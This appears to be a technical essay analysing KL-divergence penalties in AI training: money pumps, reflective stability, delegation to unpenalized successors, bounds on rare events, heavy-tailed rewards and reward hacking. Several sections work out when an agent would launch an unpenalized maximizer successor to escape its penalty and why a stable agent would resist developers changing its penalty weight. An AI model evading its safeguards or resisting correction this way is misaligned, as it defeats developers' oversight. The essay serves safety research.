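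The agent would pay at most 1 − 0.620 = 0.380 to remove B. Of this, 0.269 is the reward it would otherwise lose by choosing B 26.9% of the time, and the remaining 0.111 is the penalty it no longer incurs. Someone who knew they sometimes pressed the wrong button would sensibly pay up to 0.269, and Fudenberg and Strzalecki suggest fear of such accidents as one reason to want a smaller menu. But the agent would also pay a fee of 0.3, which leaves it with a reward of 0.7, slightly less than the 0.731 it would average if it kept B.

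A smaller penalty weight makes the two parts easier to tell apart. At β = 0.1, the agent chooses A more than 99.99% of the time, so removing B hardly changes the outcome. But the agent would still pay up to 0.069 to remove it, nearly all of that to avoid the penalty. If the fee is 0.05, paying it lowers the agent's reward from almost 1 to 0.95 and has almost no effect on which option it chooses. An observer who saw only outcomes and fees would struggle to explain why it paid.

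The example depends on rescaling the base policy. If the original base weights stay in place, A still carries its full penalty, so paying 0.3 to remove B leaves the agent with a value of only 0.007, and it prefers to keep both options. An agent with an entropy bonus has the opposite weakness. It would pay 0.3 to add B to a menu containing only A, because it values having both options at 1.313 before the fee. Its average reward, net of the fee, would drop from 1 to 0.431.

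Money-pump arguments usually assume that an agent always takes the option it prefers. This one doesn't, because accepting or refusing an offer is also a choice that the penalty covers. If the base policy accepts half of such offers, the agent accepts the fee of 0.3 with probability

exp(0.7) / ( exp(0.7) + exp(0.620) ) = 0.52.

If the base policy accepts only 1% of the time, the agent accepts about 1.1% of the time, because the difference in value is too small relative to β to move the agent far from the base policy.

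For the same reason, a trader can take reward from the agent without a sequence of trades. If the agent chooses between A and A with a fee of 0.3, again with an even base policy, it pays the fee 42.6% of the time and gets nothing in return. Judged by reward, this is a dominated choice. But paying sometimes maximizes J, because never paying would move the agent further from the base policy than the saving is worth. With a base policy that pays 1% of the time, the figure falls to 0.7%. How much a trader can take from such an agent therefore depends heavily on its base policy.

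### What the agent would have to care about

Including the menu in the description of each outcome would protect the agent from every charge of this kind, but it could also excuse any other behaviour, as could adding the policy to the outcome. To limit this, Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them. The dispute is then whether an agent may rationally care about the probability with which it chose something.

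Yudkowsky discusses a human version, in which people who prefer a certain million dollars may enjoy feeling certain. The essay accepts that this feeling can have value, but says it does not fit into expected utility, where probabilities only serve as weights. It also warns that someone who treasures a minute of certainty may be giving up much more valuable things for it. The feeling at least gives people a reason for their preference, as real effort would, but an ordinary training penalty involves neither the feeling nor the effort.

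If we say that the model cares only about reward, the paid restriction is a real loss, but so is every choice of B, which we can see without a money pump. Either J would be the wrong account of the model's preferences, or the model would be bad at pursuing them. If we say that it cares about how its policy scores on J, with the penalty applied to its own choices, it loses nothing by paying and its plans are consistent. The money pump for independence harms the agent by its own standards only if J ranks complete lotteries over outcomes, whatever produced them, and the agent considers only what can still happen. A defender of the outcome reading has to describe the model this way, unless they also accept that branches that can no longer be reached still matter.

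Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, while coherence arguments about AI are meant to predict what advanced systems will be like. The prediction relies on some pressure that removes wasteful behaviour. Training on J supplies such pressure, but only against behaviour that lowers J. It would teach a model to avoid trades that are bad for reward and penalty taken together, but also to accept the paid restriction about half the time if the base policy did. Removing that habit would require pressure that depends only on reward, such as competition with other systems or an agent's decision to hand its choices to a successor without the penalty.

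## Checking whether the agent would keep its own penalty

An agent that can rewrite its own program, or hand its work to another system, may be able to remove its penalty. In the two-option example, the agent earns an average reward of 0.731 because it picks B 26.9% of the time. If it rewrote itself to always pick A, it would earn 1. The online post *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* presents this as the standard objection to designs that make an agent randomize, since an agent that becomes smart enough to rewrite itself has an incentive to remove any randomization into worse options. If the objection is right, a KL penalty lasts only until the agent can remove it.

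### Which goal judges the rewrite

*Satisficers want to become maximisers* makes a similar objection to satisficers, which are agents that stop trying once their expected utility reaches a set level. Yudkowsky explains in *Reflective stability* that a satisficer would approve of building another satisficer, but may also approve of building a maximizer, because it expects the maximizer's results to be good enough. He calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if it would only build successors that think similarly in that respect.

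*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when an agent with a utility function would change itself. In the paper's model, each action also selects the policy or utility function that the agent will use at the next step. Suppose a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 whatever happens. If it judges the future by the utility function it will have by then, it uses the bug. If it ignores how the change would affect its later behaviour, it is indifferent, and may damage itself by accident. If it foresees that effect and judges it by its current utility function, it does not use the bug, because its later self would play worse chess. The paper proves that this third kind of agent makes only changes that are harmless by its original utility function, at least in the situations it actually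 reaches.

This result supports the objection if the agent's utility is the reward. Everitt and colleagues note that random exploration typically lowers expected utility, so their agent may modify itself to stop exploring. The KL-penalized agent would likewise remove its 26.9% chance of choosing B, since no mixture can beat the best option under a fixed utility function.

But an agent that judges the rewrite by J would reject it, because the rewrite would lower its score from 0.620 for the mixture to 0.307 for always picking A. The theorem doesn't cover J, because it assumes that each history's utility doesn't depend on the policy that produced it. But the same reasoning applies, because an agent that already has the highest-scoring policy cannot find a replacement that scores higher, whether or not the score is linear in the probabilities. The reasoning also requires the agent's later selves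 to agree with its plan, which they do under the usual KL penalty.

An agent with this kind of stability also has a reason to resist its developers. Everitt and colleagues point out that their agent would oppose corrections to a badly specified utility function. Changing β from 1 to 0.1 would lower J, evaluated at β = 1, by 0.313, and changing it to 10 would lower J by 0.096. The agent would therefore have a reason to prevent its developers from either weakening or strengthening the penalty.

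Whether the objection applies to a trained model depends on the model's goal, if it has one. Training on J favours policies that score well on J. A network could score well by valuing J, or by valuing the reward and randomising its choices out of habit. The second kind of network would have a reason to drop the habit once it could, and we can't tell from the training objective alone which kind we have.

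### The infrafunction reply and its price

*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* replies to the objection by making the agent's goal a concave function that scores distributions, called an infrafunction. J is an infrafunction, so it equals the worst-case expected utility over a set of utility functions.

A concave score isn't enough to keep an agent to its plans, as the money pump for independence showed. The post therefore has the agent update its goal as events unfold. Suppose the agent has seen a history h. The update replaces every utility function U in the set with

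U_h(x) = P(h) · U(x) + E[ U · 1(not h) ],

where x is a complete history that begins with h, P(h) is the probability of reaching h, and 1(not h) equals 1 for histories that do not begin with h and 0 for those that do. The last term is a constant. It records how much of U's expected value comes from the branches that did not happen.

By the post's dynamic-consistency theorem, if an agent optimizes the updated goal after h, its overall policy is at least as good under the original goal as if it had rewritten itself to optimize any other infrafunction from that point on. The proof in *Infrafunctions Proofs* mostly unpacks the definition. Averaging U_h over what follows h gives the expected value of U for the whole policy, so the updated score of a continuation is the original score of the complete plan.

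For example, suppose an agent's set contains two utility functions. One gives A a value of 1 and B a value of 0, and the other gives the reverse. The agent scores a policy by the lower of its two expected utilities, so for a single choice it does best to choose A and B with equal probability. Now suppose a fair coin is tossed first, and the agent is guaranteed A on tails. If it still chooses with equal probability on heads, its overall chance of A is 75% and the policy scores 0.25. With the updated goal, the agent takes into account that it would have got A on tails, so it chooses B on heads and the policy scores 0.5.

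The drawback is similar to that of counting past risks. The agent's goal now depends on what it would have done in other branches, which the post concedes is undesirable. For example, the agent in the two-option example might face its choice after a coin toss, whichever way the coin lands, with the KL penalty applied to final outcomes. It should then pick A on heads 46.2% of the time if it would always have picked A on tails, but 96.2% of the time if it would have picked A on tails half the time. A successor that took over after the toss would also need to know what the agent would have done had the coin landed the other way.

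A KL penalty on the agent's own choices avoids this drawback, because the chain rule gives each choice a separate term. But the penalty has no term for choices that another program makes.

### A successor without the penalty

Suppose the agent in the two-option example can install a program that makes the choice for it, and the penalty doesn't cover the program's choice. At β = 1, making the choice itself is worth 0.620 to the agent. Installing a copy of itself is worth 0.731, because the copy's choices carry no penalty, and installing a program that always picks A is worth 1. These values leave out the penalty for the decision to install. The agent therefore prefers a maximizer to a copy of itself, whereas Yudkowsky's satisficer may approve of building a maximizer but need not prefer it.

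How often the agent installs the maximizer depends on the base policy. The agent installs it 59% of the time if the base policy does so half the time, and about 1.5 times in a million if the base policy does so once in a million times. The penalty is effective here because the maximizer adds only 0.380 to the value of choosing.

A more capable successor could add much more. Let q be the probability that the base policy launches an unpenalized maximizer, and let G be the extra reward from launching it, compared with the soft value of carrying on without it. The best policy launches it with probability p, where

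p / (1 − p) = q / (1 − q) · exp(G/β).

With q at one in a million, this gives:

| Extra reward from the successor | Probability that the best policy launches it |
|---|---|
| 5β | 0.015% |
| 10β | 2.2% |
| 13.8β | 50% |
| 15β | 77% |
| 20β | 99.8% |

The break-even gain is 13.8β because the natural logarithm of a million is 13.8. At that gain, launching for certain and never launching score almost the same. At β = 0.04, a gain of 20β is a reward of 0.8, which a successor could provide by raising the success rate on a task from 10% to 90%.

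A probability of one in a million is not especially low for a language model. A particular script of 100 tokens has about that probability if the model assigns 87% to each token, and the chance of launching a maximizer is the total probability of all the scripts that would launch one. Making launches ten times rarer raises the break-even gain by only 2.3β. If the base policy launched a maximizer one time in a billion, the best policy would still launch one 33% of the time for a gain of 20β.

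The agent also incurs the launch penalty only once, however long the successor runs. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps, and doing it well means departing from the base policy by 0.1 nats at each step. An agent that did the work itself would incur a penalty of 100β, while one that launched a successor to do it would incur 13.8β.

### Extending the penalty to histories or outcomes

We could try to fix this by penalizing complete histories, including everything the successor does. Whether this works depends on the distribution we compare those histories with. If we count the successor as part of the environment, its probabilities cancel in the log-ratio like the rest of the environment's, and the penalty for launching the successor with certainty is still 13.8 nats.

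Computing the penalty over final outcomes alone can't increase it either, and may reduce it, because of the data-processing inequality. If the base policy produces the successor's result by ordinary means 1% of the time, guaranteeing that result incurs a penalty of at most 4.6 nats. The penalty still covers the successor's results, so delegating the work doesn't exempt the agent. But it compares those results with a base distribution that already includes the rare launches.

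One way to include the successor's behaviour in the penalty is to count its actions as the agent's own and compare each with what the base policy would do in the same situation. If the successor departed from the base policy by 10 nats in total, a gain of 20β would shrink to 10β, and the launch probability would fall from 99.8% to 2.2%. No successor could then score higher on J than the policy that already maximizes it, so the agent would gain nothing by launching one that behaved differently. It is hard to decide what counts as a successor, because a coding agent starts many programs in its ordinary work and may also persuade a person to act for it.

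Another possibility is to compare histories with a fixed record of normal ones from a world without such successors. Nobody then has to identify the successor, because its unusual effects are enough to incur a penalty. However, the penalty also applies to unusual events that the agent did not cause.

### Whether stability comes from the goal or the base policy

A commenter on *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* argued that the post misidentifies what makes quantilizers stable. Quantilizers are agents that sample from the top of a base distribution because they assume a bound on their utility function's average error under that distribution. According to the commenter, this bound already makes an ordinary quantilizer stable, and "most of the difficulty" is hidden in it. For the bound to hold, the base distribution must rarely choose a policy that builds an optimizer that does great harm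 while scoring well.

The commenter also doubted that dynamic consistency was the relevant property. They wanted instead an agent that almost never follows a plan that gets around its safeguard indirectly, for example by building an optimizer that doesn't randomize.

Another reader suggested that a quantilizer should be stable because it acts as if it believed the bound, but then doubted this because the base distribution might favour actions that turn the agent into something else. A base distribution of human behaviour would not include rewriting oneself to stop being a quantilizer, but it could include building a new agent. If people were equally likely to build a quantilizer or a plain optimizer, the reader saw no reason for a quantilizer to choose the quantilizer. The first commenter agreed that assuming the bound seemed wrong, and asked how anyone could show that a base policy was safe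 without running it many times and so sampling its most dangerous behaviour.

The commenter's point about indirect plans is correct for a KL penalty, and even the assumed bound would not keep the expected error small. Suppose the average difference between stated and true utility under the base policy is at most 0.001. A successor that the base policy launches once in a million times could then be overrated by as much as 1,000. A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% multiplies the probability of a launch by at most 100, so the expected error from launches is at most 0.1. If launching raises the stated reward by 20β, an agent that maximizes J launches the successor 99.8% of the time, and its expected error could be 998. This agent's goal is stable in that it does not want to replace J, but it can launch the successor while keeping J.

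The commenter did see an advantage in infrafunctions over histories. If the goal treats the agent's actions and its successors' actions alike, or becomes more cautious whenever the world enters an unfamiliar state, the agent can work out that launching a particular optimizer would be bad. The agent randomizes to guard against the worst case, so it would also build successors that randomize. The commenter suggested drawing simple, conservative boundaries around familiar states and plans, and lowering the guaranteed utility when the agent crosses one.

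But such a goal also gives the agent a reason to stop people from doing things that lead to unfamiliar states. The commenter thought this was probably unavoidable, because the goal can't cover the consequences of successors without covering all consequences. A goal that covers only policies doesn't give the agent this reason, unless interfering with people itself crosses a boundary.

A KL penalty against a fixed record of normal histories has the same side effect. Suppose people do something in 1% of the recorded histories, but half the time where the agent now operates. The difference adds 1.61 nats to the penalty even if the agent didn't cause it. If the agent could bring the frequency back to 1%, it would give up as much as 1.61β in reward to do so. A penalty that compares π with π0 in the same environment creates no such incentive at the level of complete histories, because people's responses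 cancel. The successor's responses cancel too, which is why this penalty doesn't cover the successor.

*Detect Goodhart and shut down* proposes writing a safeguard into a preference over outcomes instead. Its agent pursues a goal g if g is correctly specified, and otherwise shuts down. The designers describe what they want in several overlapping ways and hold some descriptions back as a test. For example, the agent's goal might be to put hot coffee on the user's desk within five minutes, while the held-back checks require no loud noises and no change in the number of people in the house. If a plan made purely for g fails the checks, the agent has evidence that g is wrong. The post notes that this goal can fit von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory if whether g is correctly specified counts as part of the outcome.

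The proposal's author calls it reflectively stable, but a commenter objected that an agent that prefers some plans to shutting down might try to influence the test. The author replied that the agent would want an accurate result, as a patient does from a medical test, because the result determines what it should do next. This requires the agent to treat the correctness of g as a fact it can't influence, which the author acknowledges could be very difficult to specify. If designers could specify this, the agent would have a reason to build the same condition into any successor, since a successor that pursued a faulty g would bring about outcomes the agent did not want. An agent with a KL penalty on its own actions has no comparable reason to pass the penalty on.

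## Judging what a penalty on policies guarantees about outcomes

Developers who add a KL penalty usually care more about what an agent will do than about how it ranks lotteries. Even if J expresses preferences only over policies, staying near a base policy might still keep the agent from causing bad outcomes. How well this works depends on the size of the divergence, the rewards, and the base policy.

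### How far a limit on divergence limits an event

Take an event such as a coding agent deleting its user's files. Suppose it has probability ε under the base policy and p under the trained policy, and let K be the KL divergence between the two policies over a whole episode. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence cannot grow if we ignore everything except whether the event happened, so

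p · log(p/ε) + (1 − p) · log( (1 − p)/(1 − ε) ) ≤ K.

Expanding the logarithms turns the left side into p · log(1/ε) plus (1 − p) · log(1/(1 − ε)), minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The middle term is never negative, and the entropy is at most log 2. Therefore

p ≤ (K + log 2) / log(1/ε).

With K = 10 nats and ε at one in a billion, the limit is 10.693/20.723, or about 52%. This is a weak guarantee, because an event that the base policy would almost never cause could happen more than half the time. For the same event, other divergences give these limits:

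| Divergence K (nats) | Limit from the formula | Highest probability possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.8% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 8.2% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 51.6% | 51.6% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 97.1% |

The formula is loose for small divergences but almost exact at 10 nats. If the agent's actions determine whether the event happens, the agent can reach 51.6% by raising the event's probability without otherwise changing the base policy's relative probabilities. It can make an event certain once K reaches log(1/ε), so 10 nats are enough to guarantee any behaviour that the base policy produces at least once in 22,026 episodes. Over a 500-token reply, 10 nats average only 0.02 nats per token.

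Choosing a base policy that makes the event rarer lowers the limit only slowly, because the limit depends on the logarithm of ε. To bring the limit down to 1% at K = 10, the event's base probability would have to be about 10⁻⁴⁶⁴.

### What bounded rewards add

An agent that maximizes J with a fixed β is more restricted than this, provided that its rewards are bounded. Suppose they all lie between 0 and R, and the agent's actions determine the outcome, as in text generation. The best policy, proportional to π0 · exp(r/β), can then raise the odds of an event by a factor of at most exp(R/β):

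p/(1 − p) ≤ ε/(1 − ε) · exp(R/β).

With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is 22,026, so a one-in-a-billion event has a probability of at most 0.0022%, or about one in 45,000. This agent's divergence can't exceed R/β = 10 nats, because the penalty would then be larger than any reward it could gain. Yet replacing the penalty with a cap of 10 nats would allow the same event a probability of 52%. The cap allows more because the agent can use all 10 nats on one rare event even if the gain is small, whereas the penalty subtracts 0.1 from its objective for every nat.

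The guarantee weakens quickly as β falls. The limit is 33% at β = 0.05 and 98.6% at β = 0.04. The guarantee also requires β to stay fixed, but Kwa and colleagues note that developers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target. In that case, only the weaker bound for a given K applies.

Some other distance measures give less protection than the KL divergence. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider a cap on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. A cap of 0.01 would let the agent raise the probability of any event by one percentage point, even an event that the base policy never causes, which a finite KL divergence would rule out. They prove that under such a cap, only actions that maximize expected reward become more likely, which is the behaviour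 the cap should restrain when the reward is wrong.

### When rewards have no upper limit

Kwa and colleagues studied rewards without an upper limit. Their results depend on whether the base policy's rewards have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of exceeding a value x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, as with financial returns. They proved that if the tail is heavy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the base policy is arbitrarily small.

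The proof raises the probability of extreme rewards just enough to make them matter. For example, suppose the base policy's reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1, which gives an average of 1.5. Now pick a threshold, raise the probability of exceeding it, and leave everything else in proportion:

| Threshold | Base probability of exceeding it | New probability | KL divergence (nats) | Average reward |
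|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 0.151 | 16.5 |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1% | 0.034 | 1,500 |
| 1 billion | 10⁻²⁷ | 0.01% | 0.005 | 150,000 |

The divergence is roughly the new probability times the logarithm of the factor by which that probability has grown. As the threshold increases, the logarithm grows slowly, while the reward beyond the threshold grows in proportion to the threshold. The average reward can therefore rise while the divergence shrinks.

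Suppose the reward is the sum of the true utility and an error, and only the error has a heavy tail. As the divergence approaches zero, the reward can grow without limit while the average true utility approaches that of the base policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

This is compatible with the bound on events, because the policy in the last row gets an extreme reward only once in 10,000 attempts and so hardly changes what happens in the world. The result therefore describes wasted optimization more than disaster, unless the rare outputs with extreme rewards are dangerous. Training could also produce other policies. With a heavy tail, the soft value is infinite, so J has no best policy and many different policies can score arbitrarily high. Kwa and colleagues consider it more likely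 that reward and divergence would both grow, which might still raise the true utility. They expect worse results if developers cap the divergence, because an agent under a cap can gain more reward by making its rare errors more extreme than by improving its ordinary replies.

The result is better when the error and the true utility are both light-tailed and independent of each other. If the utility also has no upper limit, the best policy's true utility grows without limit as β approaches zero. This result depends on independence. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which errors average zero at every level of utility but are large only when the utility is between −1 and 1. Selecting for very high rewards then selects mostly for large errors, and the true utility stops rising.

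To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were too, but its scores for random tokens were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring token sequences also found no way to raise reward substantially with little divergence. The best sequence was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of divergence and raise average reward by only 0.026. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it could have missed a better exploit.

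These measurements do not explain the reward hacking that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in earlier experiments, where true performance declined when a policy optimized a reward model too hard. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and utility are not independent in practice. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why human-feedback training works as well as it does. They suggest using bounded or light-tailed rewards, but warn that clipping rewards can create a new error. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than a moderate one.

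In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the heavy-tailed case by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model against a small reward model and judging the results with a stronger one. To create heavy tails, they raised each reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and kept its sign, which preserved the ranking of replies. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, the small model's reward kept rising while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. Under penalties based on Rényi divergences of orders 2 to 10, the stronger model's score levelled off instead. These divergences give more weight than KL does to outcomes whose probability has grown by a large factor. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence.

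A second experiment produced heavy tails without altering the rewards. The policy searched for strings of tokens that exploited an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and an independent reward model scored the decoded text. The independent score again rose and then fell under the KL penalty but leveled off under the Rényi penalties.

Both experiments support the theory, but they don't show how much of the improvement comes from the shape of the penalty, because the penalties may also differ in strength. For any policy, a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is at least as large as the KL divergence, so at the same β it is at least as strong a penalty. Zhang and colleagues agree with the earlier finding that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. The theorem still holds, but the danger it describes seems to arise mainly when a policy gives the reward model inputs far from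 its usual ones.

### Why the choice of distribution matters

Laidlaw and colleagues derived a guarantee that allows for errors in the reward. They assume that the stated reward, which they call a proxy, has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. Elsewhere the two may differ by any amount. If we measure gains over the base policy in standard deviations, then

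true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [ proxy gain − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) ],

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. The square root appears because changing the distribution can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Here the quantity is the proxy minus ρ times the true reward, whose standard deviation is √(1 − ρ²).

With ρ = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375, but a proxy gain of 0.5 does not guarantee any, because the right-hand side is negative. In the heavy-tailed example above, the chi-squared divergence rises from about 10⁵ in the first row to 10¹⁹ in the last, while the KL divergence falls. A chi-squared penalty would therefore rule out policies that a KL penalty barely penalizes.

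They also prove that penalties on action probabilities cannot give such a guarantee in general. For any penalty in a very broad class that includes KL and chi-squared, there is an environment where some policy scores higher than the base policy on the penalized objective but lower on the true reward. This can happen because a small change in how the agent acts in one state can make it much more likely to reach bad states later.

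They tested the penalties in five settings, each with a proxy that an unpenalized agent exploits. In a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed, and the agent's cars blocked the on-ramps to keep the motorway moving. In a pandemic simulator, it left out the political cost of some decisions. The proxy for diabetes treatment emphasized the cost of insulin, and in a small grid world a robot earned extra for standing in a sprinkler that made all the tomatoes look watered. The fifth setting was chatbot training, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best weight for each penalty:

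| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,330 | −1,250 | −1,150 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Diabetes | −72,600 | −599,000 | −73,400 | −48,900 | −47,600 |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

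In every setting, even the KL penalty on actions prevented the collapse seen without a penalty. But in the pandemic and diabetes settings, it left the agent about as good as the base policy, which was available without any training. In the diabetes setting, nearly all the improvement came from penalizing occupancy instead of actions, because the occupancy penalty depends on the patient's glucose levels as well as the doses. For the chatbot, the two penalties are the same. In the grid world, most of the improvement came from replacing KL with chi-squared. All these results are for well-tuned penalties, and choosing the best weight required knowing the true reward.

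The guarantee also depends on how good the base policy is. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if the base policy is close to optimal under the true reward, their bound also limits how far the trained policy can fall short of optimal. However, they construct cases where a better policy exists but the bound can never guarantee an improvement. A developer who maximized the bound in such a case would avoid reward hacking but might not improve on the base policy.

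A later paper strengthens the guarantee. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, called its protection against the worst possible true reward weak. They found the worst case exactly, among all rewards with the assumed correlation, and trained the agent to do as well as possible against it. Their bound is

true gain ≥ ρ · g − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − g²),

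where g is the proxy gain. In the example with ρ = 0.8, χ² = 1 and g = 0.9, it raises the guaranteed gain from 0.375 to 0.459. Across five environments, their agents had better worst-case returns than agents trained with the original penalty. They kept the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures, so their work supports the choice of distribution and replaces only the form of the penalty. Their bound also requires that the agent never go where the base policy never goes, because the true reward there could be arbitrarily bad.

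### Penalties towards a learned imitator

The base policy of a language model is usually a model trained to imitate people. Cohen and colleagues argue that penalizing an agent for diverging from such a model may not keep the agent close to the people the model imitates.

Part of the problem is that KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so two policies can each be close to a third and still be far from each other. Suppose the people never take a certain action, while the imitator takes it one time in a thousand. The divergence of the people from the imitator is only 0.001 nats, so training has succeeded by its usual measure. An agent that copies the imitator exactly receives no penalty, but its divergence from the people is infinite.

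Cohen and colleagues' main argument concerns new situations. They model the imitator as an ideal Bayesian predictor that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of people's behaviour and gives shorter programs more prior probability. One such program behaves like the people until some event that has never happened before, and then maximizes reward. Until that event, it makes the same predictions as a program that always behaves like them, so the training data can't favour either one. The reward-maximizing program has a lower prior probability only because it needs extra code to describe the event and the reward.

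Each extra bit of code halves the program's prior probability, so it adds at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the KL divergence. If the switch took 20 extra bits, for example, the agent could follow the reward-maximizing program from then on, and the total KL divergence would be at most 13.9 nats however long it acted. More training data helps only by including simple events that had never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that these run out extremely slowly.

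They tested part of this argument on Mixtral, an open language model, in a simulated conversation between a teacher and a student. The agent played the teacher, while the unmodified model played the student and served as the agent's base policy. The agent's reward was the positivity of the student's replies, scored by a second model. The researchers built a hard limit on KL divergence from the base policy into the agent, set at 10 or 20 nats per 256-token episode, instead of using a penalty.

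The agent learned to say nothing because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so a silent exchange produced steady, moderate rewards. With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent used much of it on the first few empty messages. By then silence had become the likely continuation, so further empty messages used almost none of the allowance. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies. With 10 nats, it managed the same strategy only some of the time.

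GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the 10-nat agent to the untrained model in only 15.3% of comparisons and the 20-nat agent in 11.3%. Ten nats can make certain a behaviour as rare as roughly one in 22,000 conversations, and the researchers doubted that real teachers stay silent throughout a conversation even that often. They concluded that the agent had probably moved further from real people than from the imitator. When they made conversations longer without raising the limit, empty messages were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A low average divergence per token is therefore a poor guide to how strange a long conversation can become.

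The experiment supports the claim that an agent can push an imitator into a simple pattern while incurring only a small KL penalty. It does not support the claim that reward-maximizing plans incur a small penalty because they are simple, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward. The evidence comes from only seven runs on one model, and the researchers discarded one run because the agent had learned too little. The theorem concerns an ideal predictor that no computer can run.

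Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the people it imitates gives it. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the remainder is the chance that the imitator asks a person for help. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, an agent's divergence from the people can't exceed its divergence from this imitator, so the penalty works as intended. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

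### Errors that earn the same reward as correct answers

Many reasoning models learn from automatic checks, whose rewards are bounded, so heavy tails are not the problem. But a check can accept a wrong answer, such as a program that passes the available tests and fails on other inputs. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) points out that the best policy under the penalty keeps the base model's odds between accepted errors and correct answers. Suppose the base model solves a task 20% of the time, cheats successfully 2% of the time and fails otherwise. With rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 0.1, the best policy passes the check almost every time and cheats 9.1% of the time. Cheating is more than four times as common as in the base model, but it still accounts for one in eleven accepted answers.

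If cheating earns even slightly more reward than honest work, the proportions change too. *GARDO* (2025), which trains image generators, shows that when two images are equally likely under the base model, only the proxy reward determines which one the best policy favours. The penalty then does nothing to stop the policy from preferring the worse image.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a more general limit in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. No method that relies only on the policy and the check can guarantee fewer errors without losing correct answers. This includes every penalty on divergence from a base policy. The proof compares two worlds with the same check and the same accepted answers, but with the correct answers and the undetected errors swapped. Training looks identical in both, so a change that reduces errors in one reduces correct answers in the other.

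Actual training can also depart from the optimum these calculations describe. *Wrong the Same Way* notes that all prompts share the model's parameters, so learning on one prompt can suppress or amplify cheating on another. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) compared ordinary training with a method that periodically replaces the base policy with the current one. Each of k stages multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β), so the final optimum should match that of a single penalty of weight β/k. The reward model's scores were similar, but the true reward was significantly higher with the replacements, which suggests that the outcome depends on the route training takes as well as on the optimum.

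A stronger penalty still involves a trade-off. In experiments for *Right in the Right Way* (2026), which combines checkable rewards with human demonstrations, a stronger KL penalty kept outputs more similar to human ones but limited the gain in reward, and removing the penalty had the opposite effect. Moya and colleagues added new information by auditing some of the accepted answers for correctness, then adjusted training to make the errors they found less likely and correct answers more likely. This reversed the decline in a language model whose correctness had been falling while its reward rose.
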